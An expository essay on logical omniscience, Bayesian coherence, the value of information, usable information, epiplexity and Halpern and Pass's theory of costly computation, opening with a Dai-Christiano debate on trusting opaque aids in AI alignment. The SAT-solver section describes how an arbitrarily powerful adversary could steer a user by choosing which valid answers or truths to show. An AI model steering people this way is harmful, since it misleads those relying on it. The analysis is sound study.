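# Logical omniscience and the difference between aids that speed up thinking and aids that change its conclusions

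## Aids that save time and aids that change conclusions

Logical omniscience is an idealization in the theory of rational belief, in which an agent is certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could read the rules of chess and know at once how the game ends under perfect play. People and computers can't, so they use calculators, look up theorems and run programs, mostly without having looked inside the tool. May an agent that trusts its own deliberation consult a tool it cannot inspect? A natural answer, which is sometimes right, is that the tool only saves time, since the agent would have reached the same conclusion without it. It is harder than it looks to say when this is true.

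A computational aid is a tool whose output follows logically from its input, so it adds no new information about the outside world. A pocket calculator is a computational aid, but a thermometer is not. A speed-up aid brings an agent sooner to a conclusion, which can be a belief or a decision, that it would have reached anyway. A conclusion-changing aid leads an agent to a conclusion it would not have reached without the aid.

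### The toaster, the SAT solver and the textbook

In 2017 Wei Dai and Paul Christiano, who both write on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), argued about such tools in the comments under Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*. Christiano hoped to build trustworthy AI systems out of machine learning, and Dai described two ways to justify trusting how such a system deliberates. The first is to work out what good reasoning is and show that the system does it. The second is to show that the system reaches roughly the same spread of answers as a group of people would if they deliberated in ideally safe conditions. Dai thought only the second was available for a system with an opaque part, such as a machine-learned imitation of a person.

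Christiano answered with the example of a toaster. He imagined that he reasons exactly as one should and owns a toaster that an ordinary engineer designed. The engineer is less capable than he is in every respect, he watched the engineer build the toaster, and it does toast bread, but he has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how engineers come to design toasters. He asked whether he must refuse to use it unless he can show that it leaves the spread of his conclusions unchanged. He added that it probably does change the spread, because what he eats slightly shifts the balance among his drives. He then asked the same question about a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical puzzles) and a textbook on relativity.

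Dai first assumed the reasoner was an AI that already reasons correctly. Such an AI would not let food influence its reasoning and could easily show that it didn't. It could check the solver's answers, and it might be able to verify that the textbook contained nothing that would manipulate or bias it. Dai used "opaque" to mean a complex object that nobody designed to be easy to reason about. An ordinary microprocessor is opaque because it may contain hidden flaws and back doors, whereas one designed to be provably correct would be transparent.

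This did not satisfy Christiano, who used himself as an example. He is happy to trust his future self, who will willingly use an opaque toaster or textbook, so he argued that there must be grounds for trust that don't depend on Dai's checks. He also denied that it would be easy to show that a toaster has no influence, because new memories change the output of deliberation by default. This objection is stronger for a textbook, since people read textbooks to acquire new memories.

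In his last answer Dai turned to empirical evidence, because a person doesn't know what correct reasoning is and can only go by experience. A toaster might change a particular outcome, but human deliberation is already so random that the toaster barely changes the overall distribution of outcomes. The textbook's reader can expect that she would have reproduced its contents herself with enough time. Any remaining difference between reading about relativity and working it out is also negligible compared with that randomness, and there is fairly strong evidence that a textbook by another human rarely leads a reader permanently astray.

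Hardly any reader would reproduce relativity in one lifetime, so "with enough time" has to mean far more time than anyone gets. The textbook is also only partly a computational aid. A patient reader could derive the slowing of moving clocks from Einstein's postulates by thought alone, but not the results of the experiments that support those postulates. Dai's argument covers the whole book only if the imagined reader is also allowed to run experiments.

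The appeal to noise also has a gap. Random variation hides a difference that is small or that changes direction from day to day, but it does not remove a bias that pushes every reader the same way, since that shifts the whole distribution. Dai made a similar point when he wrote that a textbook might contain subtle mistakes that mislead its readers on certain questions. He considered these mistakes tolerable now because nobody around can exploit them, but superintelligent opponents might be able to. If so, a textbook's safety depends partly on who else is in the reader's environment, which is odd for an aid that is supposed only to speed up thinking.

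### Answers that can be checked

The SAT solver is the cleanest of Christiano's examples, because it is a computational aid in the strict sense. SAT is short for satisfiability. The user supplies a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the program searches for an assignment of values that makes the whole formula true. Take

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies all three clauses. People encode timetables, circuit designs and much else in this form. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so finding one that works may be very hard. Checking a given assignment is easy, because you only have to substitute its values and see whether each clause comes out true.

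A report of "no solution" is harder to check because it is a claim about every assignment. Consider the four clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b) and (not a or not b). Each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause, so none satisfies them all. To confirm this, a user must try all four assignments or follow an argument that covers them. With 100 variables, there are too many assignments to try. Many solvers can write out a proof that no solution exists, which a simpler program then checks, but the proof can be vastly longer than the formula. If the solver gives no proof, the user can only repeat the work or trust the result.

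Dai reasonably held that an AI could use a solver for certain purposes because it could verify the answers. Christiano replied that satisfying assignments from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything". He gave no argument, but one is easy to supply. A formula may have many solutions that pass the check, and the adversary chooses which of them the user sees. If the formula encodes fifty requirements for a bridge, the adversary can provide a design that meets all fifty but collapses for a reason the formula doesn't cover.

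Dai asked whether one could at least use the solver to break encryption safely. This looks like a fair counterexample to "anything". Usually only one key turns an intercepted message into readable text, so the adversary cannot choose among answers, and the user can see whether the key works. But the exception is narrow, since the adversary can still report that no key exists, and the user cannot easily check that. It also doesn't cover a helper who supplies many true statements and controls which ones arrive first, because selecting among truths can also steer a reasoner with limited time.

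### Credence, coherence and expected utility

We need some probability theory to say exactly when an aid changes a conclusion. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a statement, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. One of them, coherence, governs credences at a single time. For a list of possibilities of which exactly one must hold, coherence requires that no possibility has a negative credence, that the credences of all the possibilities sum to 1, and that the credence of any statement is the sum of the credences of the possibilities in which it is true.

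A common argument for coherence goes by way of betting. Suppose somebody has credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation, and buys bets at prices that match. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has spent $105 and will collect exactly $100, whatever happens. (The argument assumes that credences go with a willingness to bet, and some people just hate betting.)

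The other norm, conditioning, governs change. An agent that learns E sets the credence of every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. In symbols, if the old credence in E was not zero,

new credence in X = (old credence in X and E) / (old credence in E).

In this example, whose numbers are invented, an astronomer is awaiting the solar eclipse of 1919. General relativity implies that the Sun bends starlight, so she has three possibilities to consider. She gives a probability of 0.2 to the theory being true and the light bending, 0.3 to the theory being false and the light bending anyway, and 0.5 to the theory being false and the light going straight. When the observations show bending, she rules out the third possibility and doubles the probabilities of the other two, which raises her credence in general relativity from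 0.2 to 0.4. The two remaining possibilities keep their ratio of two to three, since the observation gave her no reason to favour either.

Credences guide choices through expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent prefers it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

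EU(A) = the sum over outcomes o of P_A(o) × U(o).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 to her whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is greater than 4, she takes the umbrella. She would choose differently only if her credence in rain fell below 0.5, so an aid that raised it from 0.6 to 0.9 would change her belief but not her choice.

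### Uncertainty about the world and about logic

When a coin has landed under a cup and nobody has looked, the uncertainty about which side is up is empirical. Thought can't settle it; somebody has to lift the cup. When an agent has read every line of a short program that nobody has run, the agent has all the facts it needs but still doesn't know what the program will print. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts or what a known program will output. Either thought or a computer can resolve it.

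The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, used the same example in *New report* (2015), its announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. It described a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. MIRI added that most practical reasoning involves some uncertainty of this sort, and that no satisfactory theory of it existed yet. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski give the purer case of whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd. A credence of 0.5 seems right, although the definition of π already fixes the answer.

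Coherence forbids that credence of 0.5. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so its credence is the sum of the credences in all of them, which is 1. A logical falsehood holds in none, so its credence is 0. And if an agent is certain of E, and X follows from E, then X holds in every possibility where E does, so the agent must be certain of X as well. Logical omniscience therefore follows from how credences add up and isn't a further assumption. Bruno de Finetti and others defended a weaker version of coherence that lets an agent have no credence in some statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology notes that even on this version, any credence the agent does have in a logical truth must be 1, so an agent may have no credence in a claim about the googolth digit but can't have a credence of 0.5.

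One can't simply drop the rule, either. Bloom and Demski describe a bettor who gives each parity of the digit a credence of 0.5. One of the parities is false, and by the rules of logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. So the bet seems to pay a billion dollars with probability 0.5, and the bettor should pay up to $500 million for it. This is absurd, and the mistake is probably in assuming that the bettor draws out every consequence of the false parity, since anyone who could do that would know which parity was false. A theory that permits a credence of 0.5 here must therefore specify which consequences the agent has drawn so far.

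An agent that has drawn every logical consequence of what it knows can be uncertain only about facts it can't deduce, such as whether a coin hidden under a cup shows heads. It learns nothing from a correct calculator. Other agents can learn from one, and then it matters how long they would have taken to work out the answer alone.

### At a deadline and in the limit

Suppose Ann has one minute to decide whether to bet that 8,051 is prime. The bet is worth 10 to her if the number is prime and 0 if it isn't, and declining is worth 5. Each trial division takes her ten seconds, so she has time to try 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and none of them divides 8,051. About 60% of numbers of that size that aren't divisible by any of these six primes are prime, so her credence that 8,051 is prime should be about 0.6. The bet then has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for declining, so she bets. She loses,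 because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

She would have declined if she had used a calculator that factors numbers. So the calculator changes both her belief and her choice at the end of the minute. But 83 is the twenty-third prime, and Ann would have reached it by her own method in just under four minutes. Given unlimited time to think, she would reach the same conclusion with or without the calculator.

The deadline reading compares what the agent concludes with and without the aid at a fixed time, and the limit reading compares what the agent would conclude after unlimited further thought. Ann's calculator changes her conclusion on the deadline reading but only saves time on the limit reading. If she had five minutes instead of one, she would reach the same conclusion by the deadline with or without the calculator, so on the deadline reading the label depends on the deadline as much as on the calculator.

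Dai and Christiano argued about whether an aid changes the conclusions of deliberation without settling when to assess those conclusions. Dai's claim that a reader would in time have reproduced the textbook assumes unlimited time. At any deadline within a normal life, the book changes what its reader concludes about relativity. Christiano's remark about new memories is therefore true at a deadline, but whether it holds given unlimited time depends on the question. Ann's trial division is bound to end, and remembering a calculator's display won't change the factors of 8,051. Deliberation about how to live isn't guaranteed to end, or to reach the same answer regardless of such memories. Earlier in the same thread, Dai had raised the possibility that groups of people deliberating in ideal conditions would diverge, depending on the question and on who was in the group. Where that happens, there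 may be no single conclusion that the agent would have reached in the end, and a small early influence could permanently change what the agent concludes.

Even a correct and checkable answer can permanently change the conclusion. For example, a school secretary might need a timetable and plan to go through the candidates in alphabetical order, stopping at the first one that works. Alone, she would have chosen timetable A, but a solver gives her timetable K. She checks that K meets every requirement and adopts it. Her beliefs about K are true, but the school will run on a different timetable from the one she would have chosen alone. More time won't lead her back to A, because she has stopped looking.

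## Why unlimited computation leaves a calculator nothing to add

Ann bet that 8,051 was prime because her minute ran out long before she reached 83. A logically omniscient bettor would have declined at once, since it already knew that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Giving this bettor Ann's calculator would not change its credences, its choice or its expected utility. The proof is short, but we go through it slowly because each theory that gives calculators a use drops some part of it.

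### Learning what is already certain

Let X be the statement that 8,051 = 83 × 97. X is true in every possibility, so a coherent agent already gives it credence 1. Suppose a calculator displays X and the agent conditions on it. The agent's new credence in any other statement Y, such as that it will rain tomorrow, is the old credence in X and Y together divided by the old credence in X. The divisor is 1, and because X is true in every possibility, the old credence in X and Y together equals the old credence in Y. Conditioning on X therefore leaves every credence unchanged.

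The same is true when X is not a theorem, as long as the agent is certain of the input. Suppose a logically omniscient shopper knows that she is buying three tins at $1.40 each. It is not a truth of logic that her tins cost $4.20 in total, but it is true in every possibility her knowledge leaves open, so her credence in it is already 1.

Expected utility depends only on credences and utilities. The calculator leaves both unchanged, so every act keeps its expected utility and the best act is still the best. This makes the calculator a neutral aid, one that changes neither the agent's credences nor the expected utility of the agent's best choice. If the calculator costs anything, consulting it lowers the agent's expected utility by exactly the fee.

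A solver can still change what an omniscient person does when her options are tied. Suppose the school secretary who adopted timetable K is omniscient and likes all the workable timetables equally. She already knew that A and K both work, but when the solver displays K, she may as well use it. The solver counts as neutral because her credences are unchanged and she values K exactly as much as A, yet the school runs on K instead of A. To exclude this, we have to assume that she breaks ties by a fixed rule that ignores the display. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, builds a fixed tie-breaking rule into his definitions.

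### Free information and its zero case

The calculator's neutrality is a limiting case of a theorem about the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. According to the theorem, an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by conditioning never expects to do worse by taking free evidence before it chooses. Philosophers usually cite Leonard Savage's 1954 book or I. J. Good's 1967 paper, but Pettigrew points out that Janina Hosiasson had already published a proof in 1931. Frank Ramsey's notes from the 1920s contain a version that he never published.

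The theorem requires that whatever the agent learns is true, and that the things it might learn form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true in each possibility. Under these conditions, the gain is never negative, and it is positive if the agent gives any credence to learning something that would make another choice better than its present one.

Pettigrew gives an example about the weather. Sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever happens, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 21/3 = 7, so you stay in. Suppose you can first find out for free whether it is raining. With probability 2/3 you learn that it isn't, and going out is then worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so you go. With probability 1/3 you learn that it is, and you stay in for 8. Your expected utility is now about 9.33, so finding out is worth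 about 1.33.

On a windy day, though, you would have been better off not looking. Because of the true report of no rain, you go out and get 6, when you would otherwise have stayed at home and got 8. The theorem is about what you should expect before you look, so it doesn't rule out being misled by true evidence.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a proof that fits in a few lines. For each possible result e and each act A, let g(e, A) be the credence in e times the expected utility of A given e. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so it gets

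the maximum over A of [the sum over e of g(e, A)].

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it gets

the sum over e of [the maximum over A of g(e, A)].

The second quantity can't be smaller, because an agent that looks first could still pick the same act whatever it sees. Savage thought this almost obvious, because "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted in Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*).

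According to Skyrms, the gain is zero if the same act is best whatever the result, or if the agent is already certain of the result. An omniscient agent is always certain of the result of a correct computation on known inputs. Only one term in each sum therefore has nonzero weight, and the two quantities are equal. Pettigrew's definitions imply the same conclusion. He treats gathering no evidence as a degenerate case of gathering evidence, in which the agent learns a tautology in every state of the world. To an omniscient agent, a multiplication table is a list of tautologies, so reading it is equivalent to gathering no evidence.

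The theorem has exceptions. Good restricted it to evidence with negligible cost. The proof also assumes that gathering evidence doesn't change the available options. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Wheeler describes a two-player game by Martin Osborne in which each player gets 2 if neither knows the true state. If one player learns it and her opponent knows that she has, he changes his play and she gets at most 1.5.

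These exceptions mostly don't apply to the neutrality result, because it doesn't depend on the theorem. If looking at the calculator changes none of the agent's credences and costs nothing, any rule that chooses on the basis of credences and utilities will choose as before. In a game, the opponent must also already take the player to be logically omniscient. Otherwise, seeing her buy a calculator might change how he plays.

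### A ticket on a remote digit of π

Savage complained that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, takes up this complaint and adds that the problem concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. In Savage's example a method is known but too expensive to use, but in other cases nobody knows a method for finding out whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, so a person could not comply however much they spent.

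Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if a certain remote digit of π is 7, and the buyer values money in proportion to its amount. A bounded agent, which can't work out the digit, gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 1/10. The ticket is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1 to it, so it declines, for a net gain of $0.

Someone now offers this agent a free and reliable calculation of the digit. With probability 0.1 the answer is 7, and the agent buys the ticket and makes a profit of $8. Otherwise the agent declines, as before. The calculation is therefore worth 0.1 × $8 = $0.80.

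An omniscient agent already knows the digit. With or without the calculation, it buys the ticket and clears $8 if the digit is 7, and declines if it isn't, so the calculation is worth $0 to it. The $0.80 is what the bounded agent would expect to gain on this ticket by becoming omniscient, an advantage the omniscient agent already has.

If the calculation costs $1 instead, neither agent should buy it. The bounded agent would lose $0.20 on average because the answer is worth less to it than the price, while the omniscient agent would lose the full dollar because it has no use for the answer. At $0.50, only the bounded agent should buy, since it would gain $0.30 on average. Standard theory can represent only the omniscient agent's reason for not buying. A person who treated coherence as an instruction, and paid the dollar to have the right credence, would lose $0.20 on average.

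In *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, a mailing-list exchange of March 1999, Wei Dai asked what entitles the bounded agent to assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible value of the 100!-th digit of π, which has a definite value and isn't random. The reply compared the digit to a coin that has landed on the floor. You can treat heads and tails as equally likely until you make the effort of leaning over to look, and the reply suggested treating computation the same way.

 

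This view is right that effort produces an answer in both cases, but it doesn't settle the question about probability, because coherence allows a credence of 0.5 in heads and forbids a credence of 0.1 in a statement about π. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) therefore read Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent uncertainty so that an agent can learn just by thinking or computing. Some people respond by relaxing coherence, and others defend omniscience as an ideal that nobody is expected to meet.

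If we allow the bounded agent its forbidden credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7, the value-of-information theorem still applies. Skyrms extends the theorem to an agent that makes no observation and is "just going to think". The agent must regard the coming change in its credences as genuine learning, which implies that its present credence equals its expected later credence. The bounded agent meets this condition because it expects to end up with credence 1 with probability 0.1 and credence 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.1.

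### Three assumptions in one

"Unlimited computation" combines three assumptions: the agent's credences are closed under logic (logical omniscience), its deliberation uses no resources, and it takes no time to choose. These assumptions are usually made together, but they have different effects, which we can see by dropping them one at a time.

Dropping only closure shows that it is the assumption that rules out aids that change conclusions. Suppose Ann carries out her six trial divisions instantly and effortlessly, then stops for good with a credence of 0.6 that 8,051 is prime. A calculator can't save her any time, but it leads her to refuse a bet she would otherwise have taken. More time would never have changed her decision, because her routine is finished.

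Next, restore closure and let choosing take time. This agent is certain of the factors of every number but needs an hour to rank its options. A device that prints the best option saves it the hour, and the choice is the same. So the assumption of instant choice removes the speed-up aid. (There is a wrinkle here. If the bet closes in ten minutes, the device also changes what the agent does by then, though not what it believes. On the deadline reading, closure alone doesn't quite get rid of changed decisions.)

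Finally, suppose an agent knows everything and acts at once but uses a dollar's worth of electricity on each decision. A device that does the same job for ten cents saves the agent ninety cents per decision, but the agent still reaches the same conclusion at the same moment. Theories that include the cost of computation address what such savings are worth in general.

Under all three assumptions, no correct computational aid speeds up the agent's thinking or changes its conclusions. An omniscient agent would have reached the same conclusion without the aid, and the aid can't bring that conclusion sooner because the agent already has it. Standard theory therefore doesn't make calculators speed-up aids. Dai and Christiano's question about the SAT solver doesn't arise for this agent, because it has no reason to run one.

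### What a display can still teach

A display is also a physical event, and a logically omniscient agent can learn from physical events. If the shopper hasn't seen what the cashier keyed in, she learns something about the contents of the basket from the total on the screen. The till is a computational aid, since its output follows from its input, but she can learn from the output because she didn't have the input.

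A logically omniscient agent already knows the product of any two numbers it enters into a calculator, but it may still learn from the display how reliable the calculator is. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the calculator is always right and 0.1 that it is faulty, in which case it gets any given product right half the time. The agent enters 83 × 97. If the screen shows the correct answer, 8,051, the agent's credence in a fault falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If the screen shows anything else, the agent becomes certain of a fault. This information could well be useful if the agent has to decide whether to issue the same model to a team of engineers.

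The neutrality result strictly requires the agent to be certain beforehand that the machine works. A similar caveat applies to the solver that picks one satisfying assignment out of many. An omniscient user already knows all the assignments but may not know which one the solver will show, and the choice is evidence about how somebody built the solver or what they want the user to do. Such a reader can also learn the experimental results from the relativity textbook, but already knows the derivations.

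### Can computing create information?

Information theory contains a close relative of the neutrality result. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is the average of log(1/p) over the possible outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a digit with ten equally likely values has about 3.32. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the entropy of Y:

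I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X).

The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Anything you compute from X, call it t(X), can't carry more information about Y than X does, because anyone who can predict Y from t(X) could start from X, apply t and make the same prediction.

But that assumes the person can apply t. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object using the example of an encrypted message whose public key everybody knows. Someone with infinite computation could recover the message from its encrypted form and vice versa, so the two have the same mutual information with anything you might want to predict. Yet someone with limited computation who intercepts the encrypted form may be unable to read the message.

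Xu and colleagues therefore limit the decoder. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the agent is able to use. Each rule takes either X or a blank and returns probabilities for Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average of log(1/p) that any rule in V achieves, where p is the probability that the rule gave to the true value of Y. Usable information is then the improvement that X brings:

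I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y given a blank) − H_V(Y given X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only ordinary ways of reading text, the encrypted message has almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates a lot.

A single fixed digit has no entropy, so to apply this definition to Savage's digit we have to make its position random. Suppose we choose a position at random between 10^100 and 2 × 10^100, and let Y be the digit of π there. We also assume that the ten digits are about equally common in that range, which nobody has proved. The position determines the digit, so the Shannon mutual information between them is 3.32 bits. But as far as anyone knows, an agent with a laptop and an hour gets no usable information about the digit from its position. A machine that computes the digit from the position raises the usable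 information from 0 to 3.32 bits without changing the mutual information.

The definition also requires that the agent can always ignore X and predict as if it had seen a blank. This is a form of Savage's freedom to ignore the observation, and it similarly ensures that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better without the input, just as you would have done better on the windy day without the report.

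Xu and colleagues say that their measure violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies this because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and the corresponding inequality for usable information is false. Still, the two descriptions match the two ways of comparing conclusions, in the limit and at a deadline. If V is the set of rules that an agent can run in one minute, usable information measures what the agent can predict by that deadline, and the aid changes it. As V grows to include every rule, the advantage of having t(X) instead of X disappears, as expected on the limit reading.

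### Random bits and learnable structure

Usable information depends on what you want to predict. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) want to measure what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, without having to name a target in advance. One example is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess from only the rules and its own games. The trained network is large, but the rules and training algorithm are short, so by classical measures the training produced almost no information. Finzi and colleagues attribute this result to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation.

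Their definition starts from data compression. Consider every program that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. Pick the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data using it.

The epiplexity of the data is the length of the winning program, and its time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits left over. Epiplexity captures the regularities that a program can exploit within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy captures everything else. An alternating string of 0s and 1s is low in both. A string of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program does much better than guessing.

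Finzi and colleagues prove that a deterministic computation can raise time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist only if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, but its time-bounded entropy exceeds the seed's by nearly n − k bits. Hardly any of this is epiplexity, so the computation adds a lot of unpredictability but almost no structure that could be learned.

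To study structure, Finzi and colleagues experimented with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned what little pattern there was. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the estimated entropy was high and the epiplexity low. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

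An omniscient observer would learn nothing from the final row in any of the three cases, because it follows from the first row and the rule. But an ordinary laptop could do nearly as well, since running any of these rules takes only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates and a program a few lines long. By the formal definition, with any reasonable time limit, all three datasets should therefore have low epiplexity and almost no entropy once the first row is given. The experiment's estimates differ because it searches only among neural networks that training can reach, so they describe a learner that has to discover the rule from examples. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, makes a similar point that the epiplexity of simulated price paths can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

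## What a faster computer is worth when computation has a cost

If a logically omniscient agent has to pay for its electricity, a more efficient computer is worth exactly what it saves on electricity. An agent that has to work things out can gain more, because it can use the saved time to find a better choice. To measure this gain, a theory has to let the agent choose how much to compute as well as what to do. Halpern and Pass (2011) developed such a theory in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*.

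### Choosing a program instead of an act

Halpern and Pass start with a quiz in which an agent sees a number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. A logically omniscient agent always earns the $1,000. Most people without a computer would decline on all but the easy numbers.

In the theory, the agent doesn't pick an act directly. It picks a program (formally a Turing machine, which is a simple mathematical model of a computer), and the program's output is the act. Each program M has a complexity on each input t. This can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or even how hard the program is to think of. The agent's utility depends on the complexity as well as on the act and the state of the world s, so

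EU(M) = the sum over s and t of P(s, t) × U(s, t, the output of M, the complexity of M).

The agent chooses the program with the highest expected utility. If taking longer lowers utility a lot, the best program for the quiz may be a quick, fallible test that passes on the question if it hasn't reached an answer within a second.

It matters whether the agent chooses its program before or after it sees the number. If it chooses afterwards, the best program is either the one that just prints "prime" or the one that just prints "not prime", and both take almost no computation. But the agent doesn't know which of them is right. Halpern and Pass therefore allow it to be uncertain about arithmetic, including what a program will output and how long it will run, so some of the states in the sum are logically impossible.

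### Twenty digits of a combination

Suppose a safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, so there are 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. The agent has time to try 2^20 of them, which is about a million. Its chance of opening the safe is 2^20/2^40 = 1/2^20, so the attempt is worth $1,000,000/2^20, or about $0.95.

Someone now offers the agent the first 20 digits. By the usual value-of-information calculation, they are worth nothing, because they don't change the agent's credence in any statement about the secret number. But they leave only 2^20 combinations, and the agent has time to try them all. It is then certain to get the million, so the digits are worth $999,999.05.

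Halpern and Pass get this answer by applying the ordinary definition of the value of information to programs instead of acts. If q is what the agent learns, the value of computational information is

the average over q of [the highest EU(M) given q] − [the highest EU(M) without q].

The same formula gives the value of an algorithm. In another version of the quiz, a right answer before the deadline is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. Halpern and Pass don't specify the payoff for a wrong answer, so this example assumes −10. If the number is as likely to be prime as not and the agent has no useful test, guessing has an expected value of 0, so the agent passes and gets 1. Learning of a program that always gives the right answer in time is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. But if the number is drawn at random from those below 2^40, about 3.7% of which are prime, the agent can expect about 9.25 by always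 answering "not prime", and the program adds only about 0.75.

But opening the safe takes more than computation. Somebody set the combination, and no amount of thought would reveal it, so even a logically omniscient agent would have to try the dial. A file encrypted with a 40-digit key is a better example, because the file usually determines its key. The calculations give the same results, but the 20 digits now follow from information the agent already has, so a tool that supplies them is a computational aid.

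### Speed-ups and conversations

Halpern and Pass also define the value of a faster computer. A new complexity function is at most a p-speedup of an old one if no program's complexity rises and, for every program and input,

old complexity ≤ p(new complexity).

In a p-speedup where p means multiplying by 3, for example, no program gets slower and none gets more than three times as fast. The value of a p-speedup is how much it can raise the expected utility of the agent's best program.

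A computer twice as fast lets the agent with the encrypted file try twice as many keys before the deadline, which adds another $0.95. Learning one digit of the key halves the number of candidates, so it also doubles the agent's chance. Each digit is worth as much as a doubling of speed, and all 20 are worth as much as a computer about a million times as fast. The first digit adds only $0.95, while the twentieth raises the agent's chance from a half to certainty and adds $500,000.

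An agent can also ask questions. The value of conversation with an informant is

[the highest EU(M) when M can talk to the informant] − [the highest EU(M) when M gets no reply].

Suppose correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100 is worth 100. A blind guess is then worth 1. Repeated halving finds the number within seven yes-or-no questions, since 2^7 = 128, so an informant who answers seven questions is worth 99.

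The agent has to choose its program before the conversation begins, so the program's cost includes the work of understanding the replies. Halpern and Pass illustrate this with an informant who multiplies two large primes, sends the product, and reveals the number only if the agent can recover the primes. This conversation is also worth 99 if computation is free, but it is worth about nothing if computation has a cost and factoring is as hard as most people believe.

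### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a conversation in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In a version of a standard example, the verifier has two railway maps with numbered stations. The prover claims that both maps show the same network and differ only in how the stations are numbered. He knows which stations match but wants to keep this secret, and the verifier can't feasibly work it out.

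In each round, the prover renumbers the first map at random and gives the verifier the result as a third map. The verifier then tosses a coin to pick one of the two original maps, and the prover has to show how the third map matches it. An honest prover can always do so. If the originals show different networks, the third map can match at most one of them, so a cheat fails each round with probability at least one half. His chance of surviving twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

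If the claim is true, the verifier could have produced the record of this conversation alone. She guesses which map she will name, renumbers that map at random, and then follows her strategy to see which map she names. If she guessed right, she records the round as though the prover had sent the third map. Otherwise she discards it and tries again. Half the guesses are right, so each round takes two attempts on average. Nobody can tell the forged record from a real one. Cryptographers call a program that forges conversations like this a simulator. A proof is zero-knowledge if every strategy the verifier might follow has an efficient simulator.

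Micali and Pass later measured how efficient the simulator is. A proof has precision p if the simulator can reproduce any conversation that took the verifier time t within time p(t). (The function p may also depend on the length of the statement.)

Theorem 3.6 of Halpern and Pass shows that, under certain conditions, talking to a zero-knowledge prover with precision p is worth no more than a p-speedup. Roughly, this is because any program that talks to the prover and then acts can use the simulator instead. The new program chooses the same acts with the same probabilities, but it may take longer, up to the limit set by p. A p-speedup can cancel this delay, so anything the agent could gain by talking to the prover, it could also gain by upgrading its computer. In the railway example, the upgrade would be a computer about twice as fast, although the theorem strictly needs a bound on every conversation,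 not just on the average.

The conditions are demanding. The agent must already know the statement and be certain it is true, so it learns nothing from being convinced. It must never prefer more computation to less when the act is the same. It must know how long every program takes on every input and, above all, what every program outputs.

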